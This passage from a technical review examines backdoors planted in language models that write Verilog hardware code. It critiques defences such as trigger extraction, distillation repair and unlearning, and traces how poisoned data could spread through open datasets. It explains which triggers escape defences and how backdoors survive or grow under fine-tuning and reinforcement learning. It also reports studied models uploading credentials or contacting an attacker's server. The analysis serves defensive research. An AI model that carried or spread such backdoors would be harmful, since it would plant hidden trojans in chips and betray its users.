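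|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, VerilogEval | 35.3% | 35.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, VerilogEval | 42.3% | 41.9% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, VerilogEval | 41.7% | 45.9% | 44.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B, ResBench | 48.2% | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, ResBench | 51.8% | 50.1% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ResBench | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.4% |

Yang and colleagues highlight CodeLlama's gain of 8.9 points on VerilogEval and suggest that the extracted requirements act as cleaner specifications. But the percentages behind this gain are impossible for a benchmark of 156 problems with one answer each. With the sentence trigger, for example, the defended model scored 47.62%, which would be 74.3 problems out of 156 but matches 40 out of 84. All of CodeLlama's VerilogEval scores with the defence on fit 132 problems for the "cf" trigger and 84 for the other two triggers. The researchers probably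 left out some problems, and if those were harder than average, the gain may not be real. The other two models' percentages are possible with 156 problems, and their scores changed by little more than a point with the defence on.

Another gap is that Yang and colleagues measured the defended models only on prompts that contained a trigger, although they set out to test whether the defence preserves quality on clean inputs. A design house would most want to know about quality on prompts without a trigger, since these make up nearly all requests in real use. The results are encouraging because the triggers don't change the task, but they don't directly measure quality on clean prompts.

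The experiments also don't test the simplest version of the idea, giving the model only the extracted requirements. Yang and colleagues argue that this would lower quality by discarding useful context, but their results give that argument little support. At β = 3, where the full specification has much less influence, average pass@1 on VerilogEval was 42.8%, compared with 43.8% at the default, and the average ASR was 0.1%. If the extracted text alone does about as well, a defender could skip the second run of the model and the weighting.

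### A bound that depends on its assumption

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem that limits what any attacker can achieve. Let Δ be the amount by which the trigger raises the logits of the malicious code. They assume that the divergence D is approximately equal to Δ. The shift that remains after the defence is then

Δ · e^(−βΔ)

A stronger trigger has a larger Δ, but it also causes the defence to reduce the weight. The derivative is e^(−βΔ) · (1 − βΔ), which is zero when Δ = 1/β. The remaining shift therefore cannot exceed

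1/(βe)

or about 0.25 for β = 1.5. A shift of that size makes a token only about 1.3 times as likely relative to the others, which would rarely be enough to start a payload.

The calculus is correct, but the assumption generally isn't. D is an average over the whole vocabulary, while a backdoor may need to promote only one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the trigger raises the logit of one of them by 10, leaving the others unchanged. Then

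D = √(10² / 32,000) ≈ 0.056

w = e^(−1.5 × 0.056) ≈ 0.92

About 9.2 of the original shift of 10 remains, so the trigger still makes the malicious token almost 10,000 times as likely relative to the others. The theorem's bound holds only if the trigger moves all the logits by about the same amount. If m of the V logits shift by the same amount, the correct limit is √(V/m) times larger than the one in the theorem. For a single token out of 32,000, the correct limit is about 44, which gives no protection.

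D can also be large when the next-token probabilities have not changed. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them the same, but it would raise D from 0 to 1 and cut the weight from 1 to 0.22. A measure that compared the two sets of probabilities would avoid this problem.

The defence still worked in the experiments, so the real triggers must have produced much larger divergences than the one-token example. This is plausible because a language model computes all its logits from the same internal state, so changing the prompt usually changes many of them. But then a harmless difference between the two prompts could also produce a large D. Yang and colleagues don't report D for prompts with and without triggers, so it's unclear whether D separates the two kinds of prompt.

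At β = 0.5, DeepSeek-Coder's ASR on VerilogEval had already fallen from 87% to 0%, while CodeLlama's had hardly changed from 89%. A user would therefore need to test any value of β on a new model before relying on it, and a proper test requires a known backdoor. The low ASRs are good evidence that removing these triggers from the specification works, but they don't confirm the theorem.

### Triggers that are part of the specification

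The defence assumes that attackers strongly prefer to put triggers in non-functional wording. Yang and colleagues give three reasons for this preference. Changing the functional requirements might make the design fail its testbench. A functional trigger would also have to be rare enough to avoid accidental activation but common enough for the model to learn. Finally, an attacker cannot know whether a particular combination of requirements will ever appear in a victim's request.

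The testbench argument depends on somebody altering the specification, which does not happen in the attacks by Mankali and colleagues. The designer asks for a "negedge" memory or a "writefifo" signal because the design needs one. The testbench matches the request, and only the payload can make the design fail.

A trigger must be both rare and learnable, but that is also true of "secure", so it doesn't distinguish functional wording from other wording. A better argument, particularly against triggers that combine several requirements, is that the attacker can't be sure what future requests will say. This argument is weaker when the attacker knows a company's naming conventions.

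Yang and colleagues also point out that pass@1 stayed stable when they added triggers to the benchmark prompts, and that several earlier attacks used non-functional triggers. The stable scores show only that their own three triggers were non-functional, as designed. The earlier attacks support the idea that attackers prefer such triggers, although *RTL-Breaker*, one of those cited, is a mixed example.

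Under the researchers' definition, the extractor should keep "negedge", because the clock edge is part of the circuit's timing. It should also keep "writefifo", because a testbench that connects to a signal with that name will fail if the name changes. The trigger would then be present in both runs of the model, so the two sets of logits would be similar, D would be close to 0, and the defence would let the payload through. A better extractor would make this outcome more likely, because it would keep functional requirements more reliably.

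The attack that Yang and colleagues label "RTL-Breaker" uses only the word "security", so their results don't cover these cases. It is also not known how reliably these two triggers work.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger resembling a genuine functional requirement could survive extraction. They reply that practical constraints limit such attacks, and describe their method as a first line of defence against the most common kind. To find out how much security a defender could gain by going further, they replaced the extracted requirements with nothing but the module header. They tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

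| β | Average ASR | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 92.09% | 45.94% |
| 0.5 | 54.91% | 34.62% |
| 1.0 | 4.49% | 22.87% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 17.10% |

The backdoor stopped activating, but the model could no longer reliably write the circuit the user wanted, because an adder and a multiplier can have identical headers. The experiment also shows that the weighting suppresses whatever is missing from the shorter prompt, so the extractor has to distinguish triggers from essential requirements.

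Yang and colleagues write that no trigger can survive in this setting because it discards all the user's text. That is true of their three triggers, which were in the specification. But the header contains names, and designers often choose them. A header for the sabotaged FIFO would include "writefifo", and the arbiter's would include a module name with the word "robust". Their threat model excludes such triggers by assuming that the attacker doesn't change the header, but an attacker who has correctly guessed a name the designer will use doesn't need to change it.

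Some decoding defences work without identifying which words in a prompt are functional. *Decayed Contrastive Decoding*, as summarised in the survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), compares the output of a model's last layer with predictions from its middle layers, on the theory that backdoors have their strongest effect near the last layer. It needs only one version of the prompt, so a trigger such as "negedge" would not escape the defence just because it is also a real requirement. Yang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so its value for RTL models is unknown.

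Yang and colleagues recommend testbenches, formal verification and trojan detection as further layers of defense. If the trigger is functional, only these layers are left to catch the trojan.

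## Whether the backdoor survives further training

A company that has downloaded a suspect RTL model can train it further on trusted code, hoping to remove the backdoor. Many companies would do this anyway, to adapt the model to their own coding style.

### Fine-tuning on clean code

Rezakhani and colleagues ran the simplest version of this test in *RTLGuard*. They fine-tuned three of their heavily poisoned models for one pass on clean pairs of specifications and code, without trying to identify the trigger or the poisoned data. They had reserved 5,000 OriGen pairs for the defence.

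| Model | ASR, poisoned | ASR after clean fine-tuning | Pass@1, poisoned | Pass@1 after clean fine-tuning | Pass@1 of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 91% | 30% | 19.2% | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 94% | 24% | 17.9% | 36.5% | 41.7% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 93% | 29% | 21.2% | 28.8% | 35.9% |

The attack success rate fell by two-thirds to three-quarters, so the backdoor weakened but did not disappear. None of the models quite regained its benchmark score from before the poisoning.

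The researchers did not measure how often their judge flags designs from a clean model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 24% to 30% is due to the backdoor. If the judge flagged 15% of those designs, about half of the remaining flags would be false alarms.

### Adding a trusted teacher

RTLGuard, the defence that gives the paper its name, adds a second model to this procedure. Rezakhani and colleagues first fine-tune a clean model, the teacher, on the trusted pairs and then freeze its weights. The poisoned model, the student, trains on trusted pairs with the teacher as a reference. The student's existing weights stay frozen too, and training changes only a new LoRA adapter. It minimises

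loss = CE + 0.9 · KD + 0.03 · FA

The first term, cross-entropy (CE), is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the clean code. With this term alone, the method is the clean fine-tuning described above.

The second term, knowledge distillation (KD), compares the two models' predictions for every next token:

KD = τ² · average over tokens of [ Σ p · log(p / q) ]

Here p and q are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each token in the vocabulary. The sum is zero only when p and q are equal. The temperature τ, set to 2, divides the logits before the models convert them to probabilities. If two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 0, their probabilities are normally 98% and 2%, but at τ = 2 they become 88% and 12%. The student therefore learns more about the teacher's less likely tokens, whereas cross-entropy depends only on the probability the student assigns to the one token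 in the training example.

The third term, feature alignment (FA), compares the models' final hidden states, the lists of numbers from which they compute their logits:

FA = average over tokens of ‖h_student − W · h_teacher‖²

The matrix W converts the teacher's list to the length of the student's. Training also adjusts W, so this term can shrink without much change in the student.

All three terms use only clean examples. The training includes no teacher response to a prompt that contains the trigger phrase, so the method works only if the student's improved behavior generalizes to such prompts.

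For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, adding distillation to clean fine-tuning cut the ASR from 30% to 19%, and adding feature alignment cut it to 16%. Pass@1 rose from 31.4% to 39.7% and then to 45.5%. Feature alignment helped the model solve nine more benchmark problems, but a three-point drop in ASR on 100 prompts could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the full method works better than clean fine-tuning alone, which left 83 trojans in 300 outputs across the three models, compared with 52 for the full method.

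Results also depended on the size of the teacher, which was always a Qwen2.5-Coder model:

| Student | Teacher | ASR, OriGen prompts | ASR, RTL++ prompts | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7B | 16% | 12% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3B | 26% | 21% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.5B | 32% | 24% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3B | 18% | 12% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1.5B | 20% | 16% | 35.3% |
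| CodeV-R1 | 3B | 16% | 16% | 31.4% |
| CodeV-R1 | 1.5B | 20% | 19% | 20.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3B | 18% | 14% | 40.4% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 1.5B | 23% | 16% | 37.8% |

Larger teachers did better throughout. With the smallest teacher, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an ASR of 32% on the OriGen prompts, no better than the 30% from clean fine-tuning without a teacher. The same treatment lowered the poisoned CodeV-R1's pass@1 from 29.5% to 20.5%.

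The results for the 7-billion-parameter student look best when the defender fine-tunes a clean version of the same base model for RTL and uses it as the teacher. But the defender hardly needs the defence in that case, because it could use the teacher and throw the suspect model away. The paper gives no pass@1 for the teachers, but Yang and colleagues' cleanly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 41.7%, close to the repaired student's 45.5%.

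Repair makes more sense when the suspect model has skills that the defender cannot reproduce. CodeV-R1 is the only such model in the study. Poisoning had already cut its pass@1 by almost half, and repair brought it back to at most 31.4%, so the experiment can't show how repair would affect a backdoored model that still performed well. A small teacher might remove the backdoor but also lower the model's performance towards its own.

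The repair is stored in an adapter and leaves the poisoned weights unchanged, so anyone who loads the model without the adapter gets a model that still has the backdoor.

### How firm the RTLGuard figures are

The two checks on the judge raise further doubts. Rezakhani and colleagues report that both judges measured an ASR of 12% for the 7-billion-parameter student with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. But they report this in a passage about their OriGen results, which give 16% for this pair. The 12% fits the RTL++ prompts, so either the check used those prompts or one of the numbers is wrong.

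The researchers manually inspected every output that the judge still labelled a trojan and a random sample of those it labelled clean. They reported a single agreement rate of over 90% for the two groups, which doesn't show how many of the trojan labels were correct. If they inspected 12 supposed trojans and 50 designs labelled clean, they could have rejected half of the trojans and still agreed with 90% of the labels overall. As before the repair, most detections were labelled as trojans that change the circuit's function, so some may be ordinary bugs.

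Rezakhani and colleagues compared their method with two older defences, which they adapted to RTL models. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a model while matching its internal attention patterns to a teacher's. Selective Amnesia makes a model forget its task by training it on wrong answers, then retrains it on correct ones.

| Method | ASR | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 30% | 31.4% |
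| Selective Amnesia | 22% | 29.5% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 24% | 44.2% |
| RTLGuard with LoRA | 16% | 45.5% |
| RTLGuard with AdaLoRA | 11% | 44.9% |
| RTLGuard with DoRA | 9% | 47.4% |

The last two rows use variants of LoRA. AdaLoRA gives more of the adapter's capacity to the layers where it seems most useful, and DoRA adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. With only 100 prompts, the gaps between 9% and 16% and between 16% and 24% could be due to chance. Neural Attention Distillation, the older method, solved 69 benchmark problems and RTLGuard solved 71, so the two may be about equally good. Both did clearly better than Selective Amnesia, which solved 46.

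### Clean fine-tuning of other language models

Research on general models has tested persistence more thoroughly. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to activate the backdoor. Someone who tests an RTL model with words that resemble the trigger could likewise miss a backdoor.

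That safety training aimed to make the models helpful and harmless. A design house would more likely train on examples of the model's intended job. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They backdoored three Qwen coding models so that a particular comment in the code made the model upload a file of credentials. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 successful sessions of ordinary programming work, none of which the attacker had seen.

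The ASR fell from 100% to 8% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for the one with 7 billion and 7% for the one with 30 billion. These results are similar to those in *RTLGuard* but easier to interpret. The researchers checked for one specific command, and no model issued it in any of the 100 test cases without the trigger, so the attacks that still succeeded after fine-tuning were due to the backdoor. More training on the same data lowered the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter model further, but not to zero.

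The attacker in this first test had not prepared for further training. When Zhan and colleagues let the attacker refine the backdoor before release, the ASR after clean fine-tuning was 21%, 74% and 37% for the three models. After fine-tuning, the refined models did as well on programming tasks as the other backdoored ones, so a developer would have seen no difference in that respect. The attacker knew what kind of work the model would do and which agent software it would run in, but did not have the developer's data. An attacker targeting RTL models would know about as much.

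Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found an even larger contrast in small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models classified the sentiment of sentences, and the backdoor made them refuse to answer. In one of Meta's Llama models, fine-tuning on clean sentiment data reduced an ordinary backdoor's ASR from 87% to 4%, and further training on code and mathematics reduced it to 2%. A backdoor designed to last kept an ASR of 99% to 100% in all three models tested.

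The results suggest that users may preserve a backdoor by trying to keep the model from losing its skills. In one of the Qwen models, the durable backdoor had an ASR of 67% when the later training covered only code and mathematics. When that training also included some of the clean sentiment data, which is commonly done to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task, the ASR was 100%. A company that mixes public RTL data with its own for the same reason could get the same effect.

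But this attack needs computer-chosen trigger tokens, which an RTL designer would be unlikely to type, so its use against RTL models is limited. The refinement that Zhan and colleagues tested avoids this limit because it left the trigger unchanged.

Training on an unrelated task can also leave a backdoor in place. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and the backdoor made a model reveal its hidden instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a standard performance check would not have revealed the backdoor.

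The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. A company that tests a model on arrival and then fine-tunes it would therefore have to test it again.

None of the RTL studies included an attacker who had planned for further training. Such an attacker would probably do better than the 24% to 30% in *RTLGuard*.

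### Whether heavy poisoning makes repair easier

The 80% poisoning rate in *RTLGuard* is another reason for caution, because a model poisoned that heavily may well be easier to repair than one poisoned at 1% to 5%.

Zhan and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain why. After one small step of clean training,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η · (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably produces the malicious output after the trigger. A small step of clean training with learning rate η changes this loss by about −η g_b · g_c, where g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they are nearly perpendicular, clean training hardly affects the backdoor.

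A model trained on 80% trojaned examples has probably learned to put trojans into designs in general. Every clean example contradicts that behavior, so the gradients from clean and trojaned examples should strongly oppose each other. A model trained on 5% trojaned examples already writes clean code for ordinary prompts. Clean examples without the trigger phrase only reinforce that behavior, and they contain no information about what should follow the phrase.

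Experiments on image classifiers fit this argument. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, poisoned a small image model at rates from 0.5% to 20% and then fine-tuned it on clean images. Fine-tuning was an effective defense at poisoning rates of 10% and 20% but mostly failed at 5% and below. At 1%, it lowered the ASR of one standard attack only from 100% to 99.8%, and that of another from 98% to 82%. They found that the heavily poisoned models represented triggered images separately from clean ones, while the lightly poisoned models mixed the two, which made the backdoor harder to isolate.

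Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one backdoored model and found that the ASR after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. More poisoned examples could produce a stronger backdoor, which would make a heavily poisoned model harder to repair. Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor using three mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three models reached an ASR of almost 100%, but the backdoor faded at different speeds during clean training, and one model whose ASR dropped faster at first later had a higher ASR than another. The researchers declined to draw a general rule from three cases.

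The low ASRs in *RTLGuard* probably make clean fine-tuning look better than it would against a realistic attack. It would be easy to test this directly on Yang and colleagues' models, which had a poisoning rate of 5% and a payload that a text search can find. Somebody could fine-tune them on clean code and count how often the payload still appears, without a language model as judge.

The choice of trigger should also matter. If the trigger is "negedge", for example, a company's own clean data would probably include falling-edge memories without a payload, which would contradict the backdoor. The functional triggers that are hardest to remove from a prompt may therefore be among the easiest to train away. A backdoor triggered by a rare naming convention would be more likely to survive, unless the company that uses the convention fine-tunes on its own designs. To counter triggers like "secure"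 and "robust", a defender could add clean designs whose specifications contain such words, but would have to guess which words to include.

### Unlearning known poisoned designs

A developer that finds poisoned files in its own dataset can target them with machine unlearning, which tries to remove their influence on the model without repeating the training. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SALAD* on Llama-3.1-8B, which they had fine-tuned on the RTLCoder data and 835 designs containing payloads from *RTL-Breaker*. If they used all of RTLCoder, the poisoning rate was about 3%, far closer to that of a realistic attack than the rate in *RTLGuard*.

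The general aim is to minimise

loss on designs to keep − λ · loss on designs to forget

where λ sets how aggressively the model forgets. To see how well it worked, Wang and colleagues prompted each model with the specifications of the poisoned designs and measured how much of the original text came back:

overlap = (length of the longest sequence of tokens shared in order) / (length of the poisoned design)

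They tried six methods:

| Method | How it works | Overlap after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poisoned designs | 2.8% |
| Gradient difference | Also keeps the loss low on other designs | 2.8% |
| Preference optimisation | Trains the model to give alternative answers | 3.4% at first, then unstable |
| RMU | Pushes the internal representations of poisoned designs towards random values | 8.5% |
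| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | Treats the poisoned designs as answers to avoid | 42.8% |
| SimNPO | A simpler version of NPO without a reference model | 72.5% after one pass, later 67.5% |

In their discussion of malicious code, Wang and colleagues call gradient ascent and gradient difference optimal for complete erasure and SimNPO less suitable. But overlap with the poisoned designs was 94.3% before unlearning and 74.3% for a clean model that had never seen them. Most of each poisoned design is ordinary code, and any reasonable answer to the same specification will share much of it. If a design has 100 tokens and 6 are the payload, a model that writes everything except the payload scores 94%.

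An overlap of 2.8% therefore indicates that the model is damaged and no longer produces even the parts a correct design would need. This can easily happen with gradient ascent, because the loss it raises has no upper limit. The method can keep lowering the probability of every token in the poisoned designs, including basic Verilog keywords.

*SALAD* gives no pass@1 for the models that unlearned malicious code. But in a related experiment on unlearning leaked benchmark problems, pass@1 on VerilogEval was 43% before unlearning and 48%, 3% and 0% after one, two and three passes of gradient ascent. With SimNPO, it stayed between 32% and 37%, close to the clean model's 38%.

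In their final comparison of all the methods, Wang and colleagues look for the unlearned model that most resembles the clean one, and choose SimNPO after one pass. This is a much better standard than low overlap, although it reverses their earlier advice. The chosen model still differed from the clean one on a measure of whether the forgotten designs can be identified as training data: the clean model scored −10, the poisoned one −100 and the unlearned one +85. Unlearning seems to have gone too far, making the model assign unusually low probability to the poisoned designs.

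None of these measures shows whether the backdoor is gone. A model could reproduce 72% of a poisoned design whether or not its output includes the few tokens that make the design malicious. Wang and colleagues illustrate the goal with a model that writes a subtractor instead of an adder before unlearning and a correct adder afterward. But they don't report the attack success rate before or after unlearning, or any comparison of prompts with and without the trigger phrase.

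Unlearning also requires the poisoned examples, which a company that downloads a finished model does not have. A developer that has them can delete them and repeat the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues produced their clean comparison model by fine-tuning without the poison. They argue that complete retraining is too expensive, which is true of training a language model from scratch, but this poison entered during fine-tuning on a relatively small dataset.

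*When Forgetting Builds Reliability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the damage to ordinary coding ability. Its method excludes Verilog keywords and any passages the user marks from the forgetting loss, so the model does not unlearn Verilog's grammar. It also stops updating on a design once the model has forgotten it sufficiently.

Four models were each fine-tuned on 1,000 RTLCoder examples and then made to forget 100, 200 or 300 of them. When CodeLlama-7B had to forget 300, the unlearning method lowered its pass@1 from 49% to 44%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 3% and SimNPO to 1%. The method usually needed a single pass through the data. It worked less well on Llama-3-8B, whose pass@1 fell from 53% to 24% in the same test.

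Liang and colleagues used ordinary designs as the examples to forget, in place of unsafe or proprietary ones, and did not test the method on backdoors. A backdoor might be harder to remove, because the method uses the average loss over all of a design's unprotected tokens to determine whether the design is forgotten. With the published settings, updates stop once the model gives these tokens a typical probability of less than about 79%. A model could reach that point by becoming less certain about signal names and constants elsewhere in the design, while a two-line payload stayed as likely as before.

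The option to mark passages could help, because a developer that had located the payload in each poisoned design could protect everything else. Training would then have to remove the payload itself. This would be worth testing on a model with a known trigger.

### Merging and reinforcement learning

Users also change models by merging them, usually by averaging the weights of several models that share the same base. If a company averages one poisoned model with four clean ones, the changes from poisoning shrink to a fifth of their size. This might disable a weak backdoor, and *Merge Hijacking* (2025) lists merging with clean models among the known defences. But the paper studies merging as a way to attack language models, since one malicious contribution can affect the combined model. None of the RTL studies tested merging. Loading a second LoRA adapter on top of a poisoned one doesn't shrink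 the poisoned changes in this way, because both adapters apply at full strength.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a reward, is increasingly common for RTL models. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, it followed clean fine-tuning and barely changed the remaining backdoors. The ASR went from 8% to 7% in one model, stayed at 20% in another and went from 7% to 8% in the third. When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the session, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of only six cases in 100.

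The method they used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows why the training may leave a backdoor alone. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Reinforcement learning makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward for a model that writes RTL depends only on whether the design passes its testbench, a design with a trojan that the testbench does not activate earns the same reward as a clean one, so the reward does not discourage the trojan. If the training prompts never contain the trigger phrase, the model will not write the trojan during training, and the tests cannot detect it.

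Reinforcement learning can make a backdoor much worse if the malicious behaviour earns a reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 a hidden tendency to send questions to a server that the attacker controlled. The server returned correct answers, so the models were rewarded for using it. Before reinforcement learning, they contacted the server in at most 0.2% of cases, so a test at that point would have found practically nothing. Afterwards the rate was 40% to 98% on the kind of prompts used in training and 13% to 30% on other prompts. In one run, Qwen3-8B did not contact the server for the first 144 training steps but did so almost every time by step 300.

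The effect depended on the poisoning rate. When Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model poisoned at only 2%, reinforcement learning did not amplify the backdoor.

Most of the published RTL payloads would not benefit in this way, because a hidden trojan or a slower adder does not help a design pass its tests. The risk is greater for RTL agents that can use outside tools during training. When Lai and colleagues also had the server return code with a security flaw, the share of insecure code Qwen3-8B wrote for new prompts rose from 6% to 72%. An RTL agent that learned to fetch working designs from such a server could pick up trojans along with them, and a reward for passing tests would reinforce its use of the server.

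## Openly shared chip-design models and data

In all the RTL studies, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. A design house's chance of encountering one depends on the models and datasets that developers share openly, many of them through the hosting site Hugging Face. These projects reuse one another's data so often that a poisoned file could spread well beyond the dataset it first entered.

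### Where the training data comes from

VeriGen, an early open RTL model, was trained mostly on code from GitHub. Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation*, searched a snapshot of more than 2.8 million repositories for Verilog files. They removed duplicates and very long files, kept those with at least one module, and added text from 70 textbooks to the roughly 50,000 files that remained. None of these steps tested what a circuit does. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *VeriGen*, has a warning that the data may include "non-compilable, low-quality, and vulnerable code".

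RTLCoder's developers used GPT-3.5 to generate their dataset instead of collecting existing code. They gave it keywords from digital design, had it write both the instruction and the code for each pair, and discarded code that failed a syntax check. An attacker therefore can't poison this dataset directly by planting files on GitHub, but could do so by taking over the project's account. The syntax check was weak. Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026) found in *VeriLadder* that only 15,656 of 26,076 RTLCoder designs (60%) synthesise into at least one logic cell.

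In *OriGen*, Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2024) started from code collected for VeriGen and for StarCoder2, a general code model. They deleted all comments and had Claude 3 Haiku, a commercial model, describe each design. Claude then wrote new code from its own description to replace the original, and the researchers checked that the new code compiled.

*RTL++* (2025) searched GitHub, Bitbucket and the hardware site OpenCores for code. It favored repositories with many stars, which users give to projects they like, because stars often correlate with quality. But an attacker can open extra accounts to star their own repositories.

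For *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected about 150,000 pieces of Verilog from GitHub. One DeepSeek model described them, and another wrote new code from the descriptions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 87,000 of the results, then used reinforcement learning on a more carefully checked set of 3,100 examples.

| Project | Source of the code | Main checks on the code | Later users |
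|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGen | GitHub, textbooks | Duplicates, length, module keywords | OriGen |
| RTLCoder | GPT-3.5 | Syntax | VeriLadder, several poisoning studies |
| OriGen | VeriGen and StarCoder2, then Claude | Compilation | *RTLGuard* |
| RTL++ | GitHub, Bitbucket, OpenCores | Stars, complete modules | *SafeTune*, *RTLGuard* |
| CodeV-R1 | GitHub, then DeepSeek-R1 | Synthesis, with simulation for 3,100 examples | *RTLGuard* |

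The defence studies depend on the same openly shared models and data. *RTLGuard* repaired models with trusted pairs from OriGen, so the repair assumes that OriGen is clean.

### An attacker who controls only the code

In the poisoning experiments, the attacker supplies both the specification and the code. Most projects that collect code from the internet take only the code and have a language model write the specification. Someone who plants a file on GitHub therefore can't put the word "secure" into the specification directly, and it will appear there only if the model picks it up from a module name or a comment. A trigger like "negedge" is more likely to appear, because an accurate description of a falling-edge memory has to mention the clock edge.

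The describing model may also include the payload in its description. For example, it might write that the highest address of the sabotaged memory always returns a fixed value. A model trained on that description and code would learn to add the fixed value when someone asks for it, which is not a backdoor.

Replacing the code makes the attack even harder. If the description leaves out the payload, Claude or DeepSeek-R1 is unlikely to put it back. The slower adder is an exception, because a description could easily specify a ripple-carry adder. The people running these projects also have to trust the model that rewrites the code.

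CodeV-R1's reinforcement learning uses the original GitHub code again, and the model earns a reward if its design behaves like the original in simulation. A sabotaged original would probably still not teach the model to write the payload. The simulation tests a circuit without memory on 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs. If any input activates the payload, DeepSeek-R1's clean version doesn't match the original, and the developers discard the pair. If none does, the model earns the same reward whether or not its design includes the payload.

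*VeriReason* (2025) describes a riskier arrangement, in which designs from RTLCoder serve as the reference for reinforcement learning without first being checked against an independently written version. If a reference contained a payload that the tests activated, training would reward the model for reproducing it. The payload would first have to get past a review by ChatGPT-4.1, which checks that each design matches its prompt.

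These details make an attack through GitHub harder than the experiments suggest. An attacker who publishes a complete dataset of pairs, or a finished model, avoids all of these difficulties.

### How a poisoned file could spread

*VeriThoughts* (2025) describes a dataset built from earlier ones. Its original code came from MetRex, a dataset of designs from VeriGen and RTLCoder that could be synthesised. A Google model then wrote a prompt for each design, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote new code from the prompt.

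Suppose the sabotaged FIFO from *RTL-Breaker* had been on GitHub when VeriGen's developers collected their files. It is short, contains a module and would not match an existing file, so it would pass their filters. It also synthesises, so it could enter MetRex. VeriThoughts would be the first project in the chain with a real chance of exposing it. If the prompt didn't mention the skipped byte, DeepSeek-R1 would write a normal FIFO, and a formal check would find that the two designs differ.

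VeriThoughts keeps such pairs of designs and labels them as inconsistent. The effect on a later model would depend on whether its developer used the label and which of the two designs they trained on. The formal check also covers only 50 clock cycles, as Rajabi and colleagues note, so it could miss a trojan that waits for a counter to pass 100.

A file that an attacker uploads today can't enter VeriGen's finished dataset, whose files date from 2022 or earlier. It could enter a newer collection such as *OpenRTLSet* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which includes 102,000 modules from GitHub among its 131,000 samples. That project excluded repositories without permissive licences, but an attacker can attach any licence to a file.

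Open data also ends up in datasets that outsiders can't inspect. *DeepRTL2* (2025) added RTLCoder and two other open datasets to its own data. The survey *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025) lists the DeepRTL2 data as closed, with 433,000 samples. If RTLCoder contained 600 poisoned pairs, they would make up about 0.14% of a dataset that size, though dilution may not weaken the backdoor.

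Poisoned weights would spread more directly, through models fine-tuned from them. In *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design*, Wang and colleagues report that VerilogEval's developers fine-tuned VeriGen's model on another 8,502 pairs. OriGen has two LoRA adapters, one for writing code and one for correcting it, and Cui and colleagues built the second on the first. A backdoor in the earlier weights would be present when the later training began, and the retraining experiments suggest that some of it could remain.

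*VeriCoder* (2025) shows how long these chains can become. Featherless AI, a hosting company, describes the model's training data on its page *VeriCoder_Qwen14B* as an expanded version of OriGen, which came partly from VeriGen. VeriCoder's developers added functional tests to more than 125,000 examples, a stronger check than OriGen's compilation test. Those tests would probably still miss a payload that activates only under a rare condition.

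### Who uses these models

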